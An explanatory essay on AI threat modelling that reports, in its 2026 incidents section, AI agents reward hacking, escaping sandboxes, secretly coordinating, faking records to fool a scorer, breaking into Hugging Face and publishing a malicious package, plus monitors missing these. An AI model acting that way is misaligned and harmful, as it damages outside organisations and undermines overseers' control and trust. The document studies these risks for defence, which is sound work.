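Suppose 1,001 possible answers to a task would get full marks, of which 1,000 are honest and one is a trick that the grader misses. A search that stops at the first full mark will land on the trick about once in a thousand times. If the trick scores *higher* than any honest answer, a thorough search for the best score will always choose it. Such a search will also choose a trick if the task has no honest answer, because then only tricks score anything. Pope's position is therefore strongest for tasks where honest work can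 earn full marks, and the replies to it are strongest for the rest.

One of Pope's critics said the disagreement was about how many combinations of training data and scoring rule would produce an AI system whose goals match its makers' goals. Nobody can count those combinations, but the two views also suggest different results for a feasible experiment, which would train increasingly capable systems against a grader with fixed blind spots and count how often they exploit them. The count should fall if better learners mainly get better at grasping what the designers meant, and rise if they mainly get better at finding the blind spots.

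### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. They escaped through a flaw in the service that supplied their software and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had already reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI system of unknown origin, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face later published its own account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and OpenAI issued a technical report in August.

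The most detailed evidence about the agents' motives comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems. Its investigators, including Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

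They were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the work. But they had also read a paper about the test, and concluded from it that a scorer would check how they had got their answers. They then spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers. Planners often imagine attackers who don't exist, and here the attackers had imagined the defence. (OpenAI's report describes the motive a little differently, as a search for solutions online.)

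Much of this was due to the tasks themselves. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, which is roughly what one would expect if agents gain most from cheating on tasks they can't solve honestly.

The number of agents also mattered. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and once one found a way to communicate, the others only had to read the messages. If 20,000 agents had worked separately, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way, the chance that at least one succeeded would have been about 86 per cent.

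Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. In every case Claude was doing a hacking exercise against an invented target. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did, because someone had misconfigured the system.

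In the case that worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It withdrew that claim six weeks later, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness and a habit of reading the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue.

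### What the companies found in their training

OpenAI's researchers reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it, and got the reward. Attempts to probe and exploit the training environment also rose during one training run.

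This is very close to what the replies to Pope describe. The designers wrongly assumed that the original was out of reach, and training reinforced the behaviour that exploited their mistake. But the two sides differ over a slightly different experiment. A rate that rises during training shows that a model learns what earns rewards, which Pope can accept. It doesn't show that a more capable model would have exploited the same mistake more often.

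Anthropic's findings fit Pope's argument better. Its researchers saw no increase in biased reasoning during training, and the problem has generally become less common from one released model to the next. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did similar things about 30 per cent of the time. But Anthropic thinks changes to its training are probably responsible for the improvement, so the grader changed here too. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

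So the disputed experiment still needs to be done. Until then, OpenAI's records justify assuming that a model will probe its training environment for mistakes, at least where some tasks have no honest solution. They don't justify assuming that training will find every mistake.

### Whether the agents were adversaries

OpenAI's agents searched for weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems and adapted to the obstacles they met, which made them adversaries even though they had nothing against the company. Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible.

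They also acted as adversaries against OpenAI's containment. Agents had already taken control of the same software service in June, and in early July OpenAI blocked the routes they had used. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within about two days agents found another way out.

It is less clear that the agents were adversaries of the people overseeing them. Agents faked entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined, though the fakes it found were all small trials. When agents explained why they wanted to tamper with their records, they wrote about fooling the automated scorer. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. In a summary with the same title as METR's report, Greenblatt (2026) says agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. One of the worst examples in the summary is an agent that proposed a malicious code change under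 a misleading description.

This evidence warrants some caution. The investigators had far too much material for people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled the investigators. A method for faking records would also deceive a human reader about as well as an automated one, whatever the agents intended when they developed it.

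Claude is a different case. It was an adversary of the systems it broke into, and it worked around obstacles in the outside world, for instance by looking for an email provider that the Python library had not blocked. But it reached the internet through an open path, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything or to evade oversight. When Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors still missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's conclusion that nothing was real. Assuming the worst about those monitors would have been right, even though nothing had been trying to fool them.

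Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics, objects to describing these incidents as AI "going rogue". In Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026), he argues that software with a fixed objective will pursue every available option unless its makers specify limits, and that talk of rogue agents makes the companies seem less responsible than they are. The companies may be responsible in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases, but his argument fits Anthropic's well and OpenAI's less well. None of the instructions in Anthropic's cases said which systems were off limits, whereas OpenAI's told agents to use only one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. METR found that OpenAI's agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was out of scope.

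It therefore makes more sense to ask whether an agent is an adversary of a particular defence than whether it is an adversary in general. The incidents are good evidence for making a worst-case assumption about a defence that blocks a capable agent from completing its task. None of the investigations found that agents had purposes of their own, so the incidents are poor evidence that they do.

How often an agent tests such a barrier also depends on its circumstances. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. That might be enough for a company with ten agents, but if the rate falls from 1 run in 100 to 1 in 10,000, ten thousand runs still have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one break-in.

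The third round of the payments exchange therefore didn't need to assume that the agent was trying to steal. If a supplier's bill is due today and the employee who approves new suppliers is on holiday, an agent whose only goal is to pay on time has a reason to get round the control. The company can test for this by giving a copy of the agent a series of such tasks and counting how often it gets round the control instead of waiting. This copy has the same assignment as the original, so its behaviour is much better evidence of what the original would do than the behaviour of a copy ordered to steal.

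## Threat modelling: stating who attacks, with what, and to what end

In the payments exchange, the critic always thought of the attack first and described the attacker afterwards, if at all. Threat modelling reverses that order. A team first lists what it wants to protect, who might attack it, and each attacker's aims, money, skill, time and access. It then looks for routes these attackers could take and decides which to block.

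For the payments agent, a first entry might read: "We are protecting the money in the company's account. The attacker is an outside fraudster who wants a payment and will spend up to $10,000 to get one. The fraudster can send the agent any message or document, but has no login to our systems." A dishonest employee and the agent itself would each need a separate entry, because each has different access and may have a different goal.

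### Attack trees

Bruce Schneier's 1999 article *Attack Trees* describes a way to search for the routes an attacker could take. The attacker's goal goes at the top of the tree, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. Some branches are alternatives, while others are steps that the attacker must complete together. In Schneier's main example, the goal is to open a safe. A thief could cut it open for $10,000 or pay $20,000 to bribe someone who knows the combination. Eavesdropping costs $60,000, because the thief must both listen in on a conversation ($20,000) and get the owner to say the combination during it ($40,000).

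Working from the bottom up, an analyst adds the costs of steps that are all required and takes only the lowest cost where the attacker has a choice. This gives the cheapest attack on the whole system, which for the safe is cutting it open.

Here is a small tree for the payments agent, with invented costs. At first the agent pays any supplier on a list it maintains itself. The company then has an employee check every new supplier against public records. Later it also has someone phone a supplier, using a number already on file, before the agent changes that supplier's bank details.

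| Route to a payment | Steps, all of which the thief needs | At first | With the check on new suppliers | With the telephone call too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False supplier | Set up a shell company and get it onto the list ($2,000); send an invoice the agent accepts ($500) | $2,500 | $11,500 | $11,500 |
| Real supplier, false account | Get into the supplier's email ($4,000); persuade the agent to change the bank details ($1,000) | $5,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
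| Dishonest employee | Bribe someone who can release payments ($20,000) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Cheapest route** | | **$2,500** | **$5,000** | **$11,500** |

The check on new suppliers adds $9,000 to the cost of the first route, but it raises the cost of the cheapest attack by only $2,500, because the fraudster switches to the second route. A stricter check would then achieve nothing against this fraudster. The telephone call raises the cost of the cheapest route to $11,500, which is more than the fraudster will spend, so the company can stop adding controls. The tree therefore gives the company a reason not to hold large payments for several days, as it offered to do in the fifth round of the exchange, because the delay would add nothing against this fraudster.

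The rule for adding up steps can mislead, because it assumes that each step takes the attacker extra effort. Suppose the company has a second AI system check the first one's payments. The tree would then include the effort of fooling both. But agents trained on similar data can probably be fooled by the same inputs, according to *AI Security Priorities*, so a message that fools the first system may fool the second with no extra effort.

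### STRIDE

An attack tree contains only the routes that somebody thought of. STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999, helps people to think of more. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat, which for the payments agent might be:

- *Spoofing*, or posing as someone else: a fraudster writes as a regular supplier.
- *Tampering*: someone alters the bank details on the approved list.
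- *Repudiation*, or denying an action: an employee denies approving a supplier, and no reliable record shows otherwise.
- *Information disclosure*: a competitor gets the agent to reveal what the company pays for parts.
- *Denial of service*: thousands of junk invoices keep the agent from paying real ones.
- *Elevation of privilege*, or gaining powers that one should not have: the agent approves a supplier itself when only an employee may do so.

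Engineers usually draw a diagram of how data moves through the system and check each point for STRIDE's six kinds of threat. The critic and the company were thinking only about theft, so they argued for five rounds without mentioning junk invoices or leaked prices. STRIDE also sorts threats by effect, so it covers an agent that approves a supplier to pay a bill on time as well as one that wants to steal. But the checklist doesn't show which of the six to spend the most money on.

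### What a stated limit does to an argument

Once the $10,000 limit is written down, the critic can object in two ways. One is to find an attack that fits the model. For example, the critic might point out that a thief could use the same false supplier against ten companies. Spreading the $11,000 cost of setting up the supplier and getting it past the check would bring the cost per company to $1,100 + $500 = $1,600, well within the limit, so the company has to respond.

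The other way is to argue that the threat model is wrong, perhaps because real fraudsters spend far more than $10,000. That argument needs evidence about fraudsters, which a cleverer attack doesn't provide. The critic made this kind of objection in the third round by claiming that the agent itself might be the thief. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that the critic might well have won the point, but the company could then have asked what this new attacker could do.

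Stating the attacker's limits doesn't stop a company from choosing a weak attacker and declaring itself safe, so it helps to have a scale that somebody else drew up. RAND, an American research organisation, published one in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024). Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The scale grades attacks by "operational capacity" (OC), and each level covers operations up to roughly the following size.

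| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One capable person, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking organisation, on a routine operation | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
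| OC5 | The most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

RAND pairs these with five security levels. A developer at security level 3 can probably stop an OC3 attack but doesn't claim to stop an OC4 attack. A theft of the weights by ten criminals would count heavily against the developer's claim to be at level 3, while a theft by a major intelligence service would not. The possibility that a foreign state could get in is therefore no objection to the claim, though it may be a good argument for aiming higher. The fraudster in the payments model has a budget at about the OC2 level.

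Claims about OC5, the top of the scale, are hard to check. *AI Security Priorities* calls for test attacks at that level but warns that few people have the skill to carry them out.

### How AI developers choose which risks to track

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling the most severe risks from their models. A developer can't prepare for every danger that someone imagines, so it needs a rule for admitting a risk to the list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out five tests, which draw partly on Meta's framework. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk from it is:

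- *plausible*: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- *measurable*: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- *severe*: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- *net new*: the attacker could not have done it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021;
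- *instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three kinds of capability passed the tests: helping with biological and chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Theft from one company's payments agent would fail at least two of them, because the loss is too small and invoice fraud is much older than 2021.

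The tests put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risk, which in the payments exchange was the company. Four of the five tests concern the danger itself, but the fifth, measurability, depends on how good the available evaluations are. A risk doesn't become smaller when nobody knows how to measure it. For example, sandbagging, where an AI system deliberately does badly in evaluations, would be both dangerous and hard to measure.

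OpenAI deals with this through a second list, its Research Categories, for risks that fail one or more of the tests but might still cause severe harm. The list includes sandbagging and undermining safeguards, and the deceitful agent of the third round would belong under the second of these. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and measurements for these risks. If a model reaches a danger threshold on the main list, OpenAI also requires that the case for its safeguards hold up against any tendency the model has to undermine them.

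A second document shows how much the list of risks depends on the rule for including them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, counts a risk if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. It covers loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Manipulation is on neither list in the 2025 framework. OpenAI dropped it as a critical risk in that revision, a decision that divided safety and security experts (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI therefore has two different lists of serious risks for the same models. It still treats the older framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

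### How outsiders scored the published models

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, published scores for the safety frameworks of twelve companies (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

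Meta scored 41 per cent and xAI 31 for risk modelling, or working out how a danger could turn into harm. The other ten companies scored between 4 and 29. Meta had published a scenario for each outcome it wants to prevent. One describes an AI system breaking into a well-protected company network without human help, and lists an ability that would make this possible. xAI had set out the main steps by which someone might misuse AI to design a biological or chemical weapon.

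No company scored above 10 per cent for looking for risks that are not yet on anyone's list, where they did worst, or for using red-teaming results to update their risk models. OpenAI and Meta had published their criteria for including risks but had not explained which criterion each excluded risk fails. Cohere did explain that it left out nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considered the research on them immature and lacking in clear threat models. This is a fair description of the research, but the lack of clear threat models is also a reason to build them.

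These marks measure what companies have put in writing, so a company could do badly despite careful internal models if its public document is vague, or do well while ignoring its own promises. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21 per cent to 20, whereas a broader rating by the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it marked, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the marking. The low scores are therefore good evidence that outsiders can't check most of these threat models, but much weaker evidence that the companies don't have any.

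### Attacks from outside the model

A threat model offers no protection against an attack that its makers left out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this and other weaknesses. Murray was a leading contributor to this paper too, so it is not independent of the SaferAI scores. Any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, so many estimates built on scenarios are lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound is useful for comparing two safeguards but is a poor basis for telling the public that a system is safe. There is also no agreed test for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

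The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees, which have much the same structure as attack trees but deal with accidents. Nuclear engineers could largely specify in advance how a reactor's parts might fail, but a general-purpose AI system can do so many things in so many settings that nobody can list its failures in this way. For ordinary cyberattacks, defenders have MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. Jackson and colleagues found no equivalent for loss of control, manipulation, or chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

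*AI Security Priorities*, a security agenda from July 2026, calls for a catalogue of the ways in which AI agents could attack the infrastructure that runs them, and ranks such threat modelling fifth among the most cost-effective projects in AI security. A model of a human insider is inadequate because agents have different strengths and weaknesses. They can coordinate with copies of themselves and try thousands of routes at once, but they need a person's help to plug in a USB stick, follow someone through a locked door or read a password in a notebook. The agenda also recommends separate models for different attackers and organisations, since a criminal gang that hijacks an agent poses a different problem from an employee who misuses one.

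In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had foreseen something close to its agents' escape in July. Under cyberattacks, it had noted that a model able to get past its sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability to track every other risk. OpenAI misjudged which models could do this, so a longer list of threats would not have helped. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

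### Lists without ranking

Long lists are also hard to use. *Beyond the Mandate*, the threat model for Google's payments protocol, lists attackers, targets, kinds of access and goals that allow 4 × 11 × 14 × 6 = 3,696 combinations. Most of them make no sense, but if even one in a hundred does, a security team has 37 attacks to consider and no indication of where to begin.

An attack tree ranks routes by their cost to the attacker, but the cheapest attack isn't necessarily the most likely or the most damaging. Comparing attacks by likelihood and damage requires probabilities and losses, and Stelling and colleagues found that no company had published these for its risk scenarios. Nvidia has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but doesn't seem to apply it to particular scenarios. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, but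 doesn't rate the paths that lead to them.

### Models that age

Most risk models are, as Jackson and colleagues put it, snapshots of a likely attack on an assumed set of defences. But attackers and defenders both adapt, sometimes within a single attack. STRIDE and similar methods also date from a time when attackers were people whose abilities changed slowly.

RAND's scale has a mild form of this problem because it measures attacks in people, months and dollars. If AI agents let one criminal with $10,000 do what used to take ten professionals several months, that criminal has moved from OC2 to OC3. The levels still mean the same thing, but a developer's idea of who belongs at each level is out of date. A developer that chose security level 3 to keep out criminal gangs may now need level 4 to keep out the same gangs.

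OpenAI's framework became outdated faster. In April 2025 the company defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It had not yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need, so it wrote that development would have to halt until it had. It needed those safeguards sixteen months later, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) stated that OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it.

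In between, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, which no longer fitted its systems. Constantin reports that the company paused about two weeks of training and required a new kind of monitoring for training its most capable models. The monitoring should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing required.

### Showing a model wrong

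This history shows why a written threat model is useful, though it can also be read as a failure of threat modelling. OpenAI had committed in advance to a description of a dangerous model, so it could recognise that Astra fitted the description, and anyone could see that the safeguards for that case were missing. If OpenAI had relied on a general sense that its models were not yet dangerous, it would have had nothing definite to correct.

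Jackson and colleagues suggest making such corrections routine. Developers would keep a register of the assumptions behind each risk model, with the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it. They would revise the model on fixed dates and also when something relevant happens, such as a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable AI system. OpenAI's governance framework already promises a little of this, since it requires the company, when it accepts a risk, to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might stop holding. The payments company could do the same by writing next to its $10,000 limit, "Revise this if a fraudster is known to have spent more on a company of our size."

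This kind of correction has limits for catastrophes, though. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to prevent the events that would test them. Researchers can still test one step at a time. If a model assumes that AI makes novice hackers twice as likely to complete a certain task, they can give some novices an AI system, give others none, and compare the results. This can show that one assumption is wrong, but it can't show that the whole scenario is right or that the list of scenarios is complete.

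A developer can also revise a threat model in its own favour. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. Outsiders could notice this only because the draft was public. Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that had weakened without a clear explanation. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, it is hard to tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

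A detailed threat model is also useful to attackers, so publishing all of it would be unwise. Participants in the workshop favoured sharing the general findings widely and keeping the detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. The payments company can likewise keep its attack tree from fraudsters but show it to an outside auditor, and ask the auditor to find an attack route that costs less than $10,000.

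## Attaching probabilities and costs to imagined attacks

An attack tree shows the payments company what a theft would cost the thief, but not how likely the theft is or how much the company would lose. To produce such figures, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose in *Dark Speculation* that one group write detailed stories of catastrophe and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability of each and the loss it would cause.

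### An invented bomb in Atlanta

The US government already does part of this for terrorism. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there have been too few large terrorist attacks for that. The US Treasury shares the cost of such attacks with insurers, so every year since 2017 it has described an imaginary attack and asked them what they would have to pay.

The imagined attack for 2024 was a car bomb that scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta on a Tuesday morning. The description gave the street corner, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods at the edge of the contaminated area. Insurers' estimated losses totalled about $10.1 billion, based on the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024). The government would have paid $4.5 billion of that and recovered it later through a surcharge on policyholders. Nearly all of the $4.5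 billion would have gone to captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves. The large ordinary insurers would have received nothing, because their losses fell within their deductibles.

The 2026 exercise was closer to the subject of AI, with an imagined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts the losses at about $14.6 billion, including $12.9 billion in cyber losses. Both years' totals are probably too low because they leave out small insurers and liability claims. Liability claims made up about 12 per cent of the losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001.

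The Treasury asks what an attack would cost but not how likely it is, so its approach is a precedent for only half of the proposal. Commercial modellers also estimate the likelihood. RMS's *Quantifying US Terrorism Risk* describes a model that covers 35 types of attack and gives the chance of losing at least a certain sum in a year. A "100-year" loss of $100 million, for example, means that insurers have a 1 per cent chance of losing at least $100 million in any year. Such a model is necessary because there have been few large attacks, which also makes it very hard to check.

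Nuclear power shows why it helps to estimate probability and damage separately. A 1957 study for the US Congress described three hypothetical reactor accidents, with property damage ranging from $500,000 to about $7 billion. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 also estimated probabilities. It found that accidents were more likely than people had believed but would do much less harm outside the plant. The plant-by-plant examinations that regulators began to require in 1988 still left out deliberate attacks.

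### How dark speculation would work

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined yet. Writing a scenario moves an event from the third class to the second, and the event moves to the first if it happens. The proposal is meant to correct the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

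In each round, an agency produces one story, perhaps with a team of writers or the players in a wargame. The story describes who acts, in what order and in what circumstances. Ideally, it includes at least one step where somebody could have prevented the disaster by acting differently, since a defence might go there. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The agency adds their figures to its estimates for real events, publishes the result and starts on another story.

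The main reason to keep the two groups apart is that someone whose job is to imagine terrible events is badly placed to judge whether they will happen. Separate underwriters can call a gripping story nearly impossible without embarrassment. In the payments exchange, the critic did both jobs, so nobody was responsible for saying that an attack was too unlikely to bother with.

Separating the writers who imagine attacks from the underwriters who estimate their probabilities and costs doesn't help if the underwriters are just as frightened. Carpenter and colleagues consider a case in which one inflated estimate pushes the total risk past the point where a regulator would ban or delay a technology. In that case, an analyst who had never heard the story would have done better. A single bad estimate is most likely to have this effect in the early rounds, when there are few others to dilute it.

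### Frequency and size

The mathematics comes from insurance. In a *compound Poisson* model, harmful events arrive at random at a steady average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The time since the last event does not affect how soon the next one is likely to come. The average yearly loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event.

Here are two invented risks for the payments company. For simplicity, every event of a given kind costs the same.

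| | Invoice fraud | Theft of all the company's money |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | Once in 5 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| Loss each time | $500,000 | $100 million |
| Average yearly loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Standard deviation of yearly loss | $224,000 | $3.2 million |
| Chance of ten years without one | 14% | 99% |

The averages are equal, but only the second risk would ruin the company, which is why Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate the spread of losses as well as the average. The last row shows that a company learns little about rare events from experience. Ten years without invoice fraud would be some evidence that it had overestimated the rate, but ten years without a total theft would be almost no evidence about the rate of such thefts.

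A large set of probability estimates is easier to check than a single estimate, which one year without an attack can't refute. Suppose that underwriters give each of 200 unrelated scenarios a 1 per cent chance of happening in a year. They should expect about two to happen. If ten did, the underwriters would almost certainly have set the figures too low, because the chance of ten or more is below 1 in 10,000. If none did, that would be only weak evidence that the figures were too high, because the chance of that is about 13 per cent.

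Attacks are often related, though. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that several may follow quickly once somebody discovers a new technique, and that damage to a power grid can spread to transport and finance. And if an AI system working against its overseers knew which disasters they had imagined, it could choose a different one. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories secret for this reason, but that would make it harder for the people who need the stories to share them.

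### What the model proves and what nobody has tried

The paper's central result compares this process with an analyst who relies on observed events and notices each imagined risk only with probability π. On average, that analyst underestimates the yearly loss from each imagined risk by

(1 − π) × rate × average loss.

If there are ten such risks, each with an average yearly loss of $100,000, an analyst who notices 30 per cent of them will underestimate the yearly loss by $700,000. Carpenter and colleagues also deduce that speculation helps most in the early rounds, and helps less if other analysts get better at noticing risks by themselves. Their stopping rule is to hold another round only if its expected benefit is at least the cost of writing and pricing one more story.

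The model's assumptions nearly guarantee its central result. The $700,000 is the difference from the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong, and the model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If they set every rate ten times too high, an analyst who ignored all their stories would be closer to the truth. The mathematics shows what follows if underwriters can price imagined catastrophes without a consistent bias, but not whether they can.

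The paper reports no trial of the whole cycle. Only parts of it exist, such as the Treasury's exercise and the many AI scenarios that people publish without prices. Carpenter and colleagues write that the best way to refute the idea is to try it and see whether managers and policymakers find it of little use. That is a reasonable challenge but a weak test, because officials may find a number very useful even if it is wrong.

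### Long stories and many routes

Underwriters who price a story have to deal with two opposite errors, and the proposal's liking for detail makes the first of them worse.

Suppose a catastrophe needs eight steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The chance that all eight happen is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. Because each step sounds likely, listeners tend to think the whole story is likely too. Adding a step can only lower the probability, yet it often makes a story more convincing because it gives a reason for what happens next.

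The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that there would be both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second scenario includes the first, so it can't be more probable, but the second group's estimates were about three times as high.

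The Atlanta scenario is so detailed, down to the street corner and the hour, that the chance of it happening exactly as described is practically zero. Insurers need the address to work out which of their customers would suffer, but they have to assign the probability to something broader, such as any radiological attack on a large American city. In the model that Carpenter and colleagues use, a more detailed story costs more to write and gives a less noisy estimate of the loss. The model has no term for the effect of detail on how likely the story seems. The underwriters could allow for this by using the detailed story to estimate the loss and then estimating the probability of the broad class. The scenario writers would then have to keep the classes from overlapping, or the total would count the same attack twice.

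Sceptics make the opposite error when they dismiss each attack as far-fetched and conclude that they are safe. Each attack may be unlikely to succeed while the combined risk is high. If a thief has a hundred independent routes to the money, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Both calculations can apply at once. A story with eight steps at 56 per cent each has about a 1 per cent chance of coming true, but among a hundred independent stories like it, the chance that at least one comes true is a little over 60 per cent. So a sceptic who says each story is very unlikely may agree on every probability with a worrier who expects at least one to come true.

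All these figures depend on how the steps or routes are related:

- If the eight steps share a cause, such as a thief skilled enough to manage all of them, the chance of the whole story can be as high as 80 per cent. If success at some steps makes others harder, it can be zero. The figure of 17 per cent is right only if 80 per cent is the chance of each step *after* the earlier ones have happened.
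- If the hundred routes all depend on the same weakness, they work together or fail together, and the chance that any of them works is only 1 per cent. If no two can work at once, it is 100 per cent.

In every case, the average number of routes that work is one. Dependence affects only whether the successes come separately or together. A hundred wordings of the same forged invoice are much closer to one route than to a hundred.

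People can also manipulate both sums by choosing how finely to divide the steps or routes. A sceptic can split eight steps into sixteen, still give each an 80 per cent chance, and bring the answer down to 3 per cent. But if a step with an 80 per cent chance consists of two equally likely parts, each part has a chance of about 89 per cent, and the total shouldn't change. Worriers can push the answer up by listing slight variations of a route as if they were separate routes. An underwriter should therefore ask whoever supplies the numbers what would make several steps, or several routes, succeed together.

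### When another defence costs more than it saves

Once the company has estimated its expected loss, it can work out when to stop adding controls. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb gave the best-known rule for deciding this in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002).

Suppose the company expects to lose $100,000 a year, and every $10,000 it spends on security halves the remaining expected loss. The first $10,000 saves $50,000, the second saves $25,000 and the third saves $12,500. The fourth would save only $6,250, which is less than it costs, so the company should stop at $30,000 and accept an expected loss of $12,500, even though an attacker might one day get through for lack of the fourth control.

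Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the loss expected without any spending. The reason is easiest to see with steady halving. Let *D* be the expected loss with no protection, and suppose that spending *z* reduces it to *De*^(−*z*/*k*), where a larger *k* means that protection is more expensive. The total cost is

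*z* + *De*^(−*z*/*k*),

which is lowest when *z* = *k* ln(*D*/*k*), provided that *k* is less than *D*. As a share of *D* this is (*k*/*D*) ln(*D*/*k*), which is never more than 1/*e*. When protection is cheap, a little money removes most of the risk. When it is expensive, not much of it is worth having, and if halving the risk costs more than about $69,000 the company should buy none.

Gordon and Loeb wondered whether the ceiling held for every reasonable curve. In 2006 Jan Willemson showed that it doesn't, with an example in which the best level of spending reached 50 per cent of the expected loss. Under slightly looser conditions, the best level came close to 100 per cent. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the ceiling holds if each extra dollar removes no larger a *proportion* of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

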